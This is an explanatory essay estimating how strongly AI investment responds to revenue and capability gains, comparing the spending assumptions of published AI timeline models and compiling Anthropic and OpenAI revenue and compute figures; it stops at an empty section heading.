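# Estimating how strongly AI investment responds to capability gains and revenue

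## The spending feedback loop and the number that sets its strength

Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy usually rely on a projection of computing power, because AI companies have improved their systems largely by training and running them on more chips. Chips cost money, so projecting computing power also requires projecting spending. A forecaster can fix the spending path in advance, for instance by assuming that spending triples every year until 2030 whatever happens in the meantime. Economists call such a path exogenous because it comes from outside the model. Spending is endogenous if the model instead computes it from how capable AI systems have become, what they earn, or how much the economy produces.

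Endogenous spending is more realistic, but it requires a value for the responsiveness parameter, β, which is the percentage change in AI investment caused by a one percent change in AI revenue. If β is close to zero, companies and their backers spend about the same amount whether or not AI products sell. If β is one, investment rises and falls in proportion to revenue. In a forecast with a high β, a good year for AI sales speeds up later progress and a bad year delays it.

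### Around the loop

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes a cycle in which computing power supports research, research produces stronger models, stronger models bring in customers, and the customers' payments buy the next round of computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI builds GATE, its economic model of AI automation, around a similar loop for the whole economy. AI systems take over tasks, total output rises, and the extra output frees resources for more AI investment. Both readings are valid. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) let the middle of the loop stand for either GDP or a single AI firm's revenue, and they think the effects within firms are clearly under way.

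The first link in the loop is that money buys computing power. AI labs rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The hyperscaler records what it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips as capital expenditure, or capex. The lab records what it pays in a period for computing power, rented or owned, as compute spending. Adding the two together therefore counts some of the same chips twice.

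A lab can use its computing power to develop models or to serve customers, and the split can be lopsided. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. Kahn (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, citing the prospectus the company filed before its planned share listing.

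Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a lab first chooses its total computing power, and customer demand then determines how much goes to serving customers and how much to research. If demand exceeds the forecast, the lab earns more money but has less computing power left to develop its next model. If demand falls short, research gets the surplus and the lab runs at a loss. Unexpectedly high revenue can therefore slow model improvement for a while, even though it pays for more computing power later.

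Better models take time to raise revenue, and nobody knows how much time. Amodei was highly confident that AI systems matching Nobel laureates across many fields were a few years away at most. He was much less sure whether trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one year later, two, or possibly even five. The strength of the link between capability and revenue may also change as the technology matures. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a theoretical study of AI growth and renewable energy, allows for a phase when each breakthrough opens new uses and adds disproportionate value, and a later phase when the main applications saturate and further gains add less.

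The remaining step, from revenue back to investment, is the one β describes. Amodei estimated that building and reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a lab has to order computing power against revenue it does not have yet. In his example, Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue after growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but a lab that ordered enough computing power to match that forecast would go bankrupt if revenue came in at $800 billion. Amodei therefore ordered less than the trend implied and accepted the risk of turning customers away. A lab that fears bankruptcy will not raise its orders in step with its most hopeful forecast, which is one reason to doubt that β must be as high as one.

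### Measuring the pieces

β is an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. On a graph with logarithmic axes it is the slope of the curve. With an elasticity of 0.5, a doubling of revenue raises investment by about 41 percent, because two to the power 0.5 is roughly 1.41. With an elasticity of one, the same doubling of revenue doubles investment.

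Both quantities in that ratio can be measured in several ways. AI companies often publish run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue, frequently a single month's, up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is far higher than the revenue it has actually collected. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May 2026, while Kahn gives its actual revenue for the first six months of the year as $16.28 billion, or only about $33 billion when doubled. Companies also define run rate differently, and some annualise bookings instead of revenue, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out.

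On the investment side, it is easy to mistake purchase commitments, which are signed obligations to pay for capacity in future periods, for current spending. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), but only $70.7 billion of that fell due within twelve months of the end of September. A forecaster who treated the larger figure as current spending would overstate spending by more than a factor of ten.

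Even perfect accounts would not settle what causes what. Friar reports that OpenAI's computing power grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She takes this as a sign that computing power makes revenue possible, but in the same essay she writes that revenue pays for computing power. The two series are equally consistent with a high β and with a world in which investors paid for capacity in advance, on faith, and revenue later caught up. Economists call this a problem of identification, meaning whether the available data could, even in principle, distinguish one value of a parameter from another. The problem is serious here because when each quantity drives the other, a line fitted through the two series gives a biased estimate of β.

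### Two responses to a capability gain

A better AI system can raise investment in two ways, which discussions of AI spending often merge. It may earn more revenue, which leads the lab or its cloud provider to invest more. β describes this response to revenue. Investment can also respond directly to capability. If a lab demonstrates a model that can finish a week of engineering work unaided, investors may put in money before any customer has paid, because they expect revenue later.

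OpenAI appears to act on both capability gains and revenue. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar lists progress in model capability alongside revenue, usage and commitments from business customers as evidence behind the company's investment decisions. Cunningham and colleagues go further and judge that investor expectations finance most of the labs' budgets, while current revenue finances a smaller share. They also ask for credible estimates of how the labs' cost of raising money changes when capabilities change, which would help measure how investment responds directly to capability gains.

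Write δ for the direct response, meaning the percentage change in investment that a one percent capability gain causes while revenue stays put. Write ρ for the percentage change in revenue that the same gain causes. Then

total response of investment to capability = δ + βρ

If, purely for illustration, δ = 0.2, β = 0.6 and ρ = 1, the total is 0.8. A researcher with excellent data who compared spending with benchmark scores would find 0.8. If they mistook that figure for β, they would overstate β by a third.

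Another reason to keep the terms apart is that capability has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues build their measure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, and note that the size of an elasticity involving capability depends on how one scales the measure. A different scale would change δ and ρ by the same factor but would not change β, because β relates dollars to dollars.

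The two responses can also act at different times. If Amodei is right that revenue could trail capability by years, then ρ is close to zero during the gap and only the direct response can raise spending. Conversely, businesses may spend years learning to use models that have barely changed, in which case revenue grows and spending rises only through β. A forecast that includes only β will miss a boom that starts before sales do, while one that uses the total response without checking it against revenue will predict that the boom continues even after the expected sales fail to appear. Amodei doubts that labs could keep spending on expectations alone for long. He argued that without revenue they could not raise money or buy the next year's computing power.

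### A two-equation example

A small model shows why the size of β matters so much. Let i be the logarithm of AI investment and r the logarithm of AI revenue. Working in logarithms turns elasticities into plain coefficients:

i = βr + u

r = γi + v

The first equation describes how investment responds to revenue. The term u covers everything else that affects investment, such as cheaper credit, a government subsidy or a change in investor sentiment. In the second equation, γ is the elasticity of revenue with respect to investment, and v covers the other influences on revenue, such as a price war.

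γ squeezes the middle of the loop into a single number. Cunningham and colleagues give the rule for doing so: multiply the elasticities along each path, then add up the paths. One path from investment to revenue passes through better models, and another passes through the capacity to serve more customers with the models a lab already has.

To solve the system, put the second equation into the first:

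i = β(γi + v) + u

Collecting the terms in i gives (1 − βγ)i = u + βv, and so

i = (u + βv) / (1 − βγ)

An outside push of size u therefore raises log investment by u/(1 − βγ). The factor 1/(1 − βγ) is the multiplier, and it adds up successive trips round the loop. The push raises investment by u, which raises revenue by γu, which raises investment by a further βγu, and so on. The sum 1 + βγ + (βγ)² + … converges to 1/(1 − βγ) as long as βγ is below one.

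The table uses a γ of 0.8 and three values of β. All four values are illustrative, not estimates. The last column shows the effect of a push that would have doubled investment without the loop.

| β | βγ | Multiplier | Final effect of a push that alone would double investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 2.5 times |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 11.9 times |

Underestimating β changes the multiplier more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the estimate is 0.6 but the true value is 0.9, the multiplier is 3.6 instead of 1.9, whereas a true value of 0.3 would lower it only to 1.3. An error of a given size also matters more when β is higher. Moving β from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the multiplier from about 1.7 to 2.3, while moving it from 0.8 to 1.0 raises it from about 2.8 to 5. Because the multiplier acts on logarithms, the gap in dollars is even wider,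 as the last column shows. The multiplier also amplifies negative shocks. With β at 0.9, a credit squeeze that would have halved investment on its own would cut it to about a twelfth.

The same algebra applies to climate feedbacks. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, studied how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, given feedbacks of total strength f, which corresponds to βγ in AI spending. As RealClimate (2007) explained their result, the warming is proportional to 1/(1 − f), which gives the range of estimates a long tail towards high values. In an account from the University of Washington, Roe said that better knowledge of the parts of the climate system does not shrink the uncertainty about its response by about the same proportion, although people expect it to.

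The example leaves out investment's direct response to capability, and adding it makes the loop stronger. If κ is the percentage gain in capability from one percent more investment, the multiplier becomes 1/(1 − βγ − δκ). With β at 0.6 and δκ at a modest 0.1, the multiplier rises from 1.9 to 2.4.

Delays, by contrast, mean that an error in β affects a forecast for 2030 less than one for 2040. The formula gives the result after every round of the loop has finished, and a round that involves building data centres is slow. If each round took two years, a four-year forecast would include the original push and two rounds of feedback. The multipliers for the three values of β would then be about 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2, much closer together than the final 1.3, 1.9 and 3.6. Adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding capacity quickly, lengthen the rounds further, and *GATE* (2025) includes them for both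 computing equipment and other capital.

When βγ is one or more, the multiplier has no finite value, because each round is at least as large as the one before and the sum grows without limit. This case calls for a model that follows growth over time, such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), where higher output finances further research. In that model, growth becomes explosive if the economic and technological loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas. How close the real loop is to such a threshold depends partly on β, which published models often set by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, assume that the investment that builds up computing power rises one-for-one with output. In the example above, a β of one would give a multiplier of 5.

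## How timeline models set the response of spending

Few published timeline models have a parameter labelled β, but most imply a value for it, because specifying how spending will grow also determines whether a good or bad year for AI revenue can change that growth. The implied values range from zero, in models that fix spending by calendar year, to one, in growth models where investment is a constant share of output. None of the modellers discussed here based their value on how investors had reacted to AI revenue.

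### Cotra's fixed path

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the starting point for most later forecasts based on computing power. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She then projected when a developer could afford that much. The projected date depends on the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms, and how much the developer is willing to spend on a single training run.

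In Cotra's biological anchors model, willingness to spend depends on the calendar year. She put the most expensive training run of 2025 at $1 billion, in 2020 dollars, and had spending double every two years from then until 2040. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* reconstructs her reasoning. By its account, she reached the doubling time by estimating what companies would pay for a whole project and how much of that would go on computing for the final training run. After 2040, growth slows until spending reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, and then spending rises with that economy at 3 percent a year. Her precedents for spending on that scale were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

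Between 2025 and 2040 the path is

spending in year t = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2)

which comes to about $180 billion in 2040. The formula contains neither AI capabilities nor AI revenue, so β is zero, and so is δ, the direct response of investment to capability. Cotra did have a motive in mind when she chose the path, namely that developers would see a clear incentive to build a transformative model. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* treats that incentive as an upper bound more than a median case, and also considers $1 billion too high for 2025. Either way, the judgement about how investors will respond enters once, when the modeller draws the path. Nothing that happens later in the forecast can revise it.

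Other forecasts of spending differ greatly from Cotra's. In 2022, 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about several of Cotra's inputs. Their median answers imply a largest training run of $35 million in the mid-2020s, with spending doubling every 8.4 years. Spending would then reach only about $120 million in 2040, roughly 1,500 times less than in Cotra's forecast. In a version of Cotra's spreadsheet that begins in 2025, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the amount needed every two years. At those rates, cheaper chips and better algorithms would take almost twelve years to make up for the difference in spending.

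The tournament's path has turned out far too slow. Even Cotra's growth rate was too low, since AI companies' spending on training has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. A better guess about the growth rate would have improved her forecast, but it would not have helped predict how spending would change if AI revenue suddenly stalled.

Cotra's variable, spending on the largest training run, also covers only part of what a lab spends. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while experiments took the rest. Such a lab can make its largest run grow much faster than its total compute spending for a few years by moving computing from experiments to that run. A β measured on total compute spending would therefore be wrong for Cotra's variable unless the split stayed constant.

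### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds makes spending depend on what AI systems can do. As effective compute (the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) rises, AI can automate a larger share of the tasks people performed in 2020, weighted by their economic value. At some point many important companies and governments "wake up" to the possibility that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. Davidson expects investment then to grow as quickly as possible until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. A later update of the model sets the wake-up at about 20 percent automation of AI research and development.

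The modeller enters one set of investment growth rates for the period before the wake-up and another for the period after it, and the simulation switches between them when automation crosses the threshold. In Davidson's original settings, the share of world output spent on computing hardware grows by 19 percent a year, the fraction of that hardware used for training grows by about 55 percent a year, and world output grows by 3 percent a year. Together, these raise spending on training by about 90 percent a year (1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03). Davidson also caps the training fraction at 10 percent. Once it reaches that cap, around 2029 in the original settings, only world output and the share spent on hardware keep growing, so growth in training spending falls to about 23 percent a year.

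This rule does not include AI revenue. Davidson sets spending as a share of world output, so it rises in proportion to output, but an AI company that doubled its sales without crossing the automation threshold would not change the growth rate. Capability changes the growth rate only when it crosses that threshold. A researcher with perfect data from before the wake-up would therefore find no effect of automation on spending growth, and would badly underestimate spending afterward.

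The size of the step has a modest effect on when takeoff occurs. The update raised post-wake-up growth in semiconductor spending from 19 to 40 percent a year, which brought takeoff forward by only about four months in the central scenario. Such a small shift is plausible because, after four years, spending is only 1.9 times as high at the faster rate as at the slower one. If effective compute is growing twelvefold a year for other reasons, it grows by that factor in about three months.

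The update's main correction was to raise the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold a year, in Davidson's original settings, to about twelvefold (from 1.3 doublings a year to 3.6). Developers had been increasing the computation used in training by four to five times a year, while algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the predicted date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That change alone would have moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

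Spending explains only part of the correction. Its growth of about 2.5 times a year produced most of the increase in physical computation, and better hardware produced the rest, but the threefold gain from algorithms was separate from both. The six-year shift from 2040 to 2034 therefore overstates how much faster spending shortens a timeline.

The update went back to a fixed path for its year-by-year scenarios. Growth in training computation slows from four times a year to 2.5 times a year in 2030, because a leading company would otherwise soon have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again on serving the resulting models. The update argued that companies are unlikely to spend that much unless AI systems appear very close to matching people at all cognitive work. This reasoning makes investment depend on capability, but the scenarios include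 only the slowdown, so spending in the spreadsheet would not speed up if capabilities arrived early.

### GATE and its planner

In *GATE* (2025), a single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides each year's world output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner chooses the division that maximises the value of household consumption over time. The model has no preset growth rate for spending and no wake-up. By default, the planner discounts future consumption at 5 percent a year and values an extra dollar less when households are richer.

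Spending on computing therefore rises with its return, which comes from automating more tasks and from running more AI workers on the tasks that AI can already do. Adjustment costs and the consumption the planner gives up limit spending. Epoch AI chose the parameter values for these effects, so the response of spending follows from assumptions about technology and preferences, not from an estimate of how investors behave.

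The adjustment-cost formula does much of the work. Let x be the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a the adjustment timescale in years, and χ the adjustment-cost exponent. Dividing GATE's formula by what the same hardware would cost at an unhurried pace gives

cost multiple = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

With the default values, adding 10 percent to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the unhurried price, adding 50 percent costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs ten times. Three settings describe investment in computing.

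| Setting | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compute investment | $200 billion a year | $50 billion to $800 billion | Spending by major AI firms of about $50 billion a quarter in 2024 |
| Adjustment-cost exponent (χ) | 4 | 3 to 5 | A judgement that AI chip supply is harder to expand than ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 2 |
| Adjustment timescale (a) | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | A study of 635 chip factory projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production |

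Initial investment sets the starting point of the path, and the exponent and timescale determine how fast investment can grow from there. Both vary enough in practice to change the cost of growth considerably. If the planner wants to add as much computing power in a year as already exists, the cost multiple is 4.3 with an exponent of 3 and 24 with an exponent of 5. With the exponent held at 4, lengthening the timescale from one year to four raises the multiple from 3.75 to 39.

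The formula also shows how strongly the planner reacts to news about the value of computing. Let q be the value of one more unit of installed computing power divided by its unhurried price. The planner keeps expanding until the cost of the last unit equals its value, which happens when

(1 + ax)^(χ − 1) = q

Suppose the planner is adding 50 percent to the stock each year and q then doubles, perhaps because AI can automate more valuable work than before. The next table shows the planner's immediate reaction, with the existing stock and the timescale held fixed.

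| Exponent | Increase in dollars spent | Increase in computing power added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |

With the default exponent, the elasticity of spending with respect to q is about 1.4 over this range, but the elasticity of the computing power added is only about 0.6. Higher costs account for the difference. This matters when using a measured β in a forecast, because β describes how spending responds, while AI progress depends on computing power, which can respond weakly even when spending responds strongly.

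Neither elasticity is β, however. GATE has no AI companies and so no AI revenue, and q depends on the value of computing in future years. A jump in this year's sales would affect the planner only if it changed those future returns. It could not do so in the basic version of the model, because the planner knows from the start exactly how much effective compute each stage of automation will require. With no news to react to, the planner invests ahead of automation.

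An optional add-on introduces investor uncertainty. The user gives the planner several possible curves relating effective compute to automation, five by default, and assigns a probability to each. The curves are identical at first, but one continues to full automation and the others flatten earlier. When automation passes the level at which a curve would have flattened, the planner discards that curve and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. If five curves start out equally likely and four of them flatten at different levels, the probability of full automation rises from 20 percent to 25, 33, 50 and then 100 percent as the planner discards those four.

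Early investment is lower with the add-on because the planner is risk-averse and gives weight to the possibility that automation will stall. The planner then has reason to raise investment sharply each time a pessimistic curve proves wrong. This is the kind of direct response to capability that δ describes, and it does not require sales to increase. However, Epoch AI requires the true curve to reach full automation, so experience can only make the planner more confident, and the add-on cannot represent investors who lose faith after a disappointing model. The strength of the effect also depends on the starting probabilities, for which GATE provides no defaults.

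Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, recommended publication and praised its treatment of hardware and software progress. He noted that the planner is not meant to represent a market, because the model has no markets for research and development. He wanted to see investment "wedges", meaning taxes, subsidies or other forces that push private investment away from what the planner would choose, and thought they could have large effects on timelines. For example, firms in a winner-take-all market may invest too much in the short run to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits. GATE has one optional wedge, which reduces the perceived return on research to reflect benefits that firms cannot capture. By default, it divides research investment by 8 when calculating returns, with a range of 2 to 20.

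Golub's objection is serious for anyone trying to infer β from the model. A lab racing its rivals may spend more after a capability gain than a planner would, and a lab that has trouble raising money may spend less. Golub conceded that, apart from research spillovers, the planner's choice would match the market outcome if markets were sufficiently complete. AI labs that depend on a few large investors and cloud providers seem far from that case. He also described some of GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs as controversial and asked for a clearer rationale for the formula.

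With median settings, GATE reaches human-level AI in 2034, but Epoch AI does not present the model's output as its own forecast. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the chosen settings and recommends GATE mainly for studying broad patterns, because the model's numbers are much less reliable.

### Growth models that fix the response at one

Davidson later worked with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek on the 2026 study of explosive growth described earlier, in which higher output finances more research. Cunningham and colleagues build on that study's framework, which can handle many feedback loops. They track five quantities that accumulate over time: algorithmic efficiency, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. For each pair, they define the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in one quantity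 speeds up the accumulation of the other. These percentages form a matrix. AI progress accelerates without outside help if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than one.

For their model of AI, Cunningham and colleagues reduce this test to a sum:

core loop + indirect economic loop + direct economic loop > 1

In the core loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. In the indirect economic loop, more capable systems raise output, higher output increases training compute and data, and these make the systems more capable. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of output with respect to capability, multiplied by the combined elasticity of capability with respect to training compute and data. In the direct economic loop, output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers,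 both of which improve the algorithms.

In both economic loops, output leads to new computing power through investment. Cunningham and colleagues set the elasticity of investment with respect to output to one for all three kinds of computing power and for data. They call this assumption "Solow-like", after Robert Solow's growth model, in which a constant share of output goes into investment. If output stands for a single AI firm's revenue and the price of computing stays the same, the assumption means that β = 1.

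They list five further elasticities that researchers would have to estimate before applying the condition, such as the effect of capability on output and the effect of training compute on capability. They leave out the response of investment because they have already fixed it.

Putting β back into their derivation in place of one is straightforward. It multiplies both economic loops, and the condition becomes

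core loop + β × (indirect economic loop + direct economic loop) > 1

In a rough calibration that holds computing power fixed, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate the actual increase per point since the launch of coding agents at about 9 percent. That puts the core loop at roughly 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.4 for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the strength of the economic loops, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

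Suppose the two economic loops add up to 0.5 under the one-for-one assumption. The total is then 1.1, and progress accelerates by itself. With β at 0.8 the total is exactly one, and with β at 0.6 it is 0.9, so growth eventually fades unless something else sustains it. The technology is the same in all three cases. If the economic loops were much weaker than 0.4, no β between zero and one would bring the total to one, and the one-for-one assumption would matter little.

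The assumption has some justification, because investment in many economies has stayed fairly close to a constant share of output over long periods, and a model of long-run growth needs a simple rule. It is harder to defend for a single AI lab over a few years, when investor funding or fear of bankruptcy can make spending grow faster or slower than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues also reason that a growing firm can afford more chips without changing their price much. That reasoning fits a small buyer better than one with hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments. GATE, by contrast, assumes steep adjustment costs, which imply that computing power rises by a smaller percentage than spending does.

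### Compute growth in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model represents in detail how AI capabilities feed back into software research, but compute growth is exogenous. The forecasters supply separate series for the leading lab's computing power and its human workforce. The group said in a reply to a reader that both inputs grow more slowly the further ahead the model projects.

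The group's earlier forecast used a steeper path. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year until December 2027, or about 40-fold in total. The forecasters calculated the annual rate by multiplying 2.25-fold growth in the world's AI computing power by 1.5-fold growth in the leading company's share. This calculation covers chip supply and competition for chips but includes no separate role for revenue.

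Under one forecaster's settings, the December 2025 model put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the group's previous timelines model had. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounted for about one year of the delay, and the other four came mostly from changes in how the model treats AI's contribution to research. The forecasters changed computing power and staff together, so the effect of computing power alone was probably less than a year.

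Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow usually point to supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the AI 2027 projections, projects that growth in global AI computing power will fall from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of bottlenecks in the lithography machines needed to make chips. It adds that the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work also assumes slower growth than the group projected in 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts longer waits for larger build-outs.

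If chip supply is the limit, there is a good case for assuming a fixed path for computing power. Higher revenue would then bid up chip prices and raise spending, but add little computing power over the next few years. β could therefore be high when measured in dollars even if the number of chips were almost fixed. The case is weaker over a longer period, because chipmakers decide how many factories to build partly based on what AI companies are willing to pay.

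Later versions kept the arrangement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then used revenue in the model for the first time, in one of three methods for estimating how capable an automated coder has to be.

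The revenue method runs from capability to revenue. The forecasters fitted a curve on which the leading AI developer's annualised revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it had just built an automated coder, and read the required capability off the curve. They chose a median current revenue growth rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year, below the tenfold growth Anthropic had achieved, because they expect growth to slow soon. In this version, slower growth in data centres can reduce revenue by slowing the growth of capability, but higher revenue cannot pay for more data centres. In the notation of the two-equation example, γ is positive and β is zero, so the loop is open.

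One of the three forecasters behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that the input series had not changed since December, although the forecaster had become more bullish about AI capital expenditure. The same forecaster noted that the model leaves out any unprecedented speed-up in the production of computing power after an automated coder arrives. They thought including such a speed-up would make a takeoff of five years or more quite unlikely, so they adjusted for it by capping the length of takeoff in their simulations.

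These forecasters may still think investors respond to revenue, even though their equations set that response to zero. Past growth in computing power, which informs their projections, already includes whatever effect revenue had on it. As long as revenue develops roughly as they expect, a fixed path and a model with the right β could produce the same forecast. Their forecasts diverge after a surprise, such as a year in which sales are three times the forecast or a price war that halves them. The models also handle policy differently. A tax on AI services would reduce revenue and eventually compute spending in a model with a positive β, whereas the user of a fixed-path model has to decide how much computing power to remove.

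### The models side by side

The table sets out what each modeller assumed. The values of β are those the rules imply for a change in AI revenue alone.

| Model | What drives spending | Implied β | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Calendar year, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP | 0 | Judgements about project budgets, with the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents |
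| Davidson (2023) | Growth rates that change when automation passes the wake-up threshold, applied to shares of world output | 0, except through world output | Growth rates chosen by the modeller, which a later update compared with observed trends |
| *GATE* (2025) | A planner's expected return on computing, less adjustment costs | None, because the model has no AI revenue | AI firms' spending in 2024, chip factory construction times and judgement |
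| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) | Output, which finances further research | Depends on the elasticities the modeller enters | A general theoretical condition |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Output, or the revenue of one AI firm | 1 | Assumption borrowed from Solow's growth model |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025, updated in 2026) | Calendar year | 0 | The forecasters' own projections, unchanged since December 2025 |

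## Revenue and compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic

One way to check these assumed values is to compare how fast compute spending and revenue have grown at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that earn most of the money in frontier AI. Until late 2026, this comparison relied on leaks and executives' remarks. Anthropic's share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), provided the first full accounts in October. OpenAI has published far less, so its figures come from estimates, leaked accounts and a few statements by its executives.

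### What Anthropic earned and spent

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to figures from the prospectus that Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $33.242 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

An amendment of 2 November added figures for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives the figures for two of the earlier quarters.

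Anthropic's quarterly compute costs have to be pieced together from several sources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, and Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Parekh reports that compute cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when the compute bill was four times as large as a year earlier. For the third quarter of 2026, MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports a 382 percent rise from a year earlier. These figures are enough to work out the cost for every quarter except the last one of 2025. The results for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to $4.38 billion, which matches Sacra's nine-month total.

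| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | about $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | about $1.39 billion | $1.76 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | about $2.05 billion | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | $2.05–3.39 billion, if spending rose every quarter | $1.00–1.66 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | about $3.39 billion | $0.72 |
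| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | about $5.55 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $0.58 |

### OpenAI's thinner record

A journalist's reporting made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and close to half of those costs, or nearly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, the company's largest supplier of computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The two estimates support each other, although OpenAI also rents from other suppliers, and some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for other things.

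Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, in an analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two labs' combined revenue run rate at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. Anthropic accounted for about $1 billion, which leaves about $5.5 billion for OpenAI.

| Year | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic compute | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI compute |
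|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $2 billion run rate | no figure |
| 2024 | $386 million | no figure | about $5.5 billion run rate at year-end | about $7 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $6.4–7.8 billion | $13.1 billion | about $17 billion |
| 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | $18.8 billion in nine months | over $40 billion run rate in August | $50 billion planned |

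Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. For Anthropic, he compares $433 million in 2023 with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The midpoints of those periods are a little over three years apart, so the endpoints alone imply growth of about 4.2 times a year. For OpenAI, spending of $7 billion in 2024 and a planned $50 billion in 2026 imply growth of about 2.7 times a year, slightly below You's threefold estimate.

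### The naive elasticity

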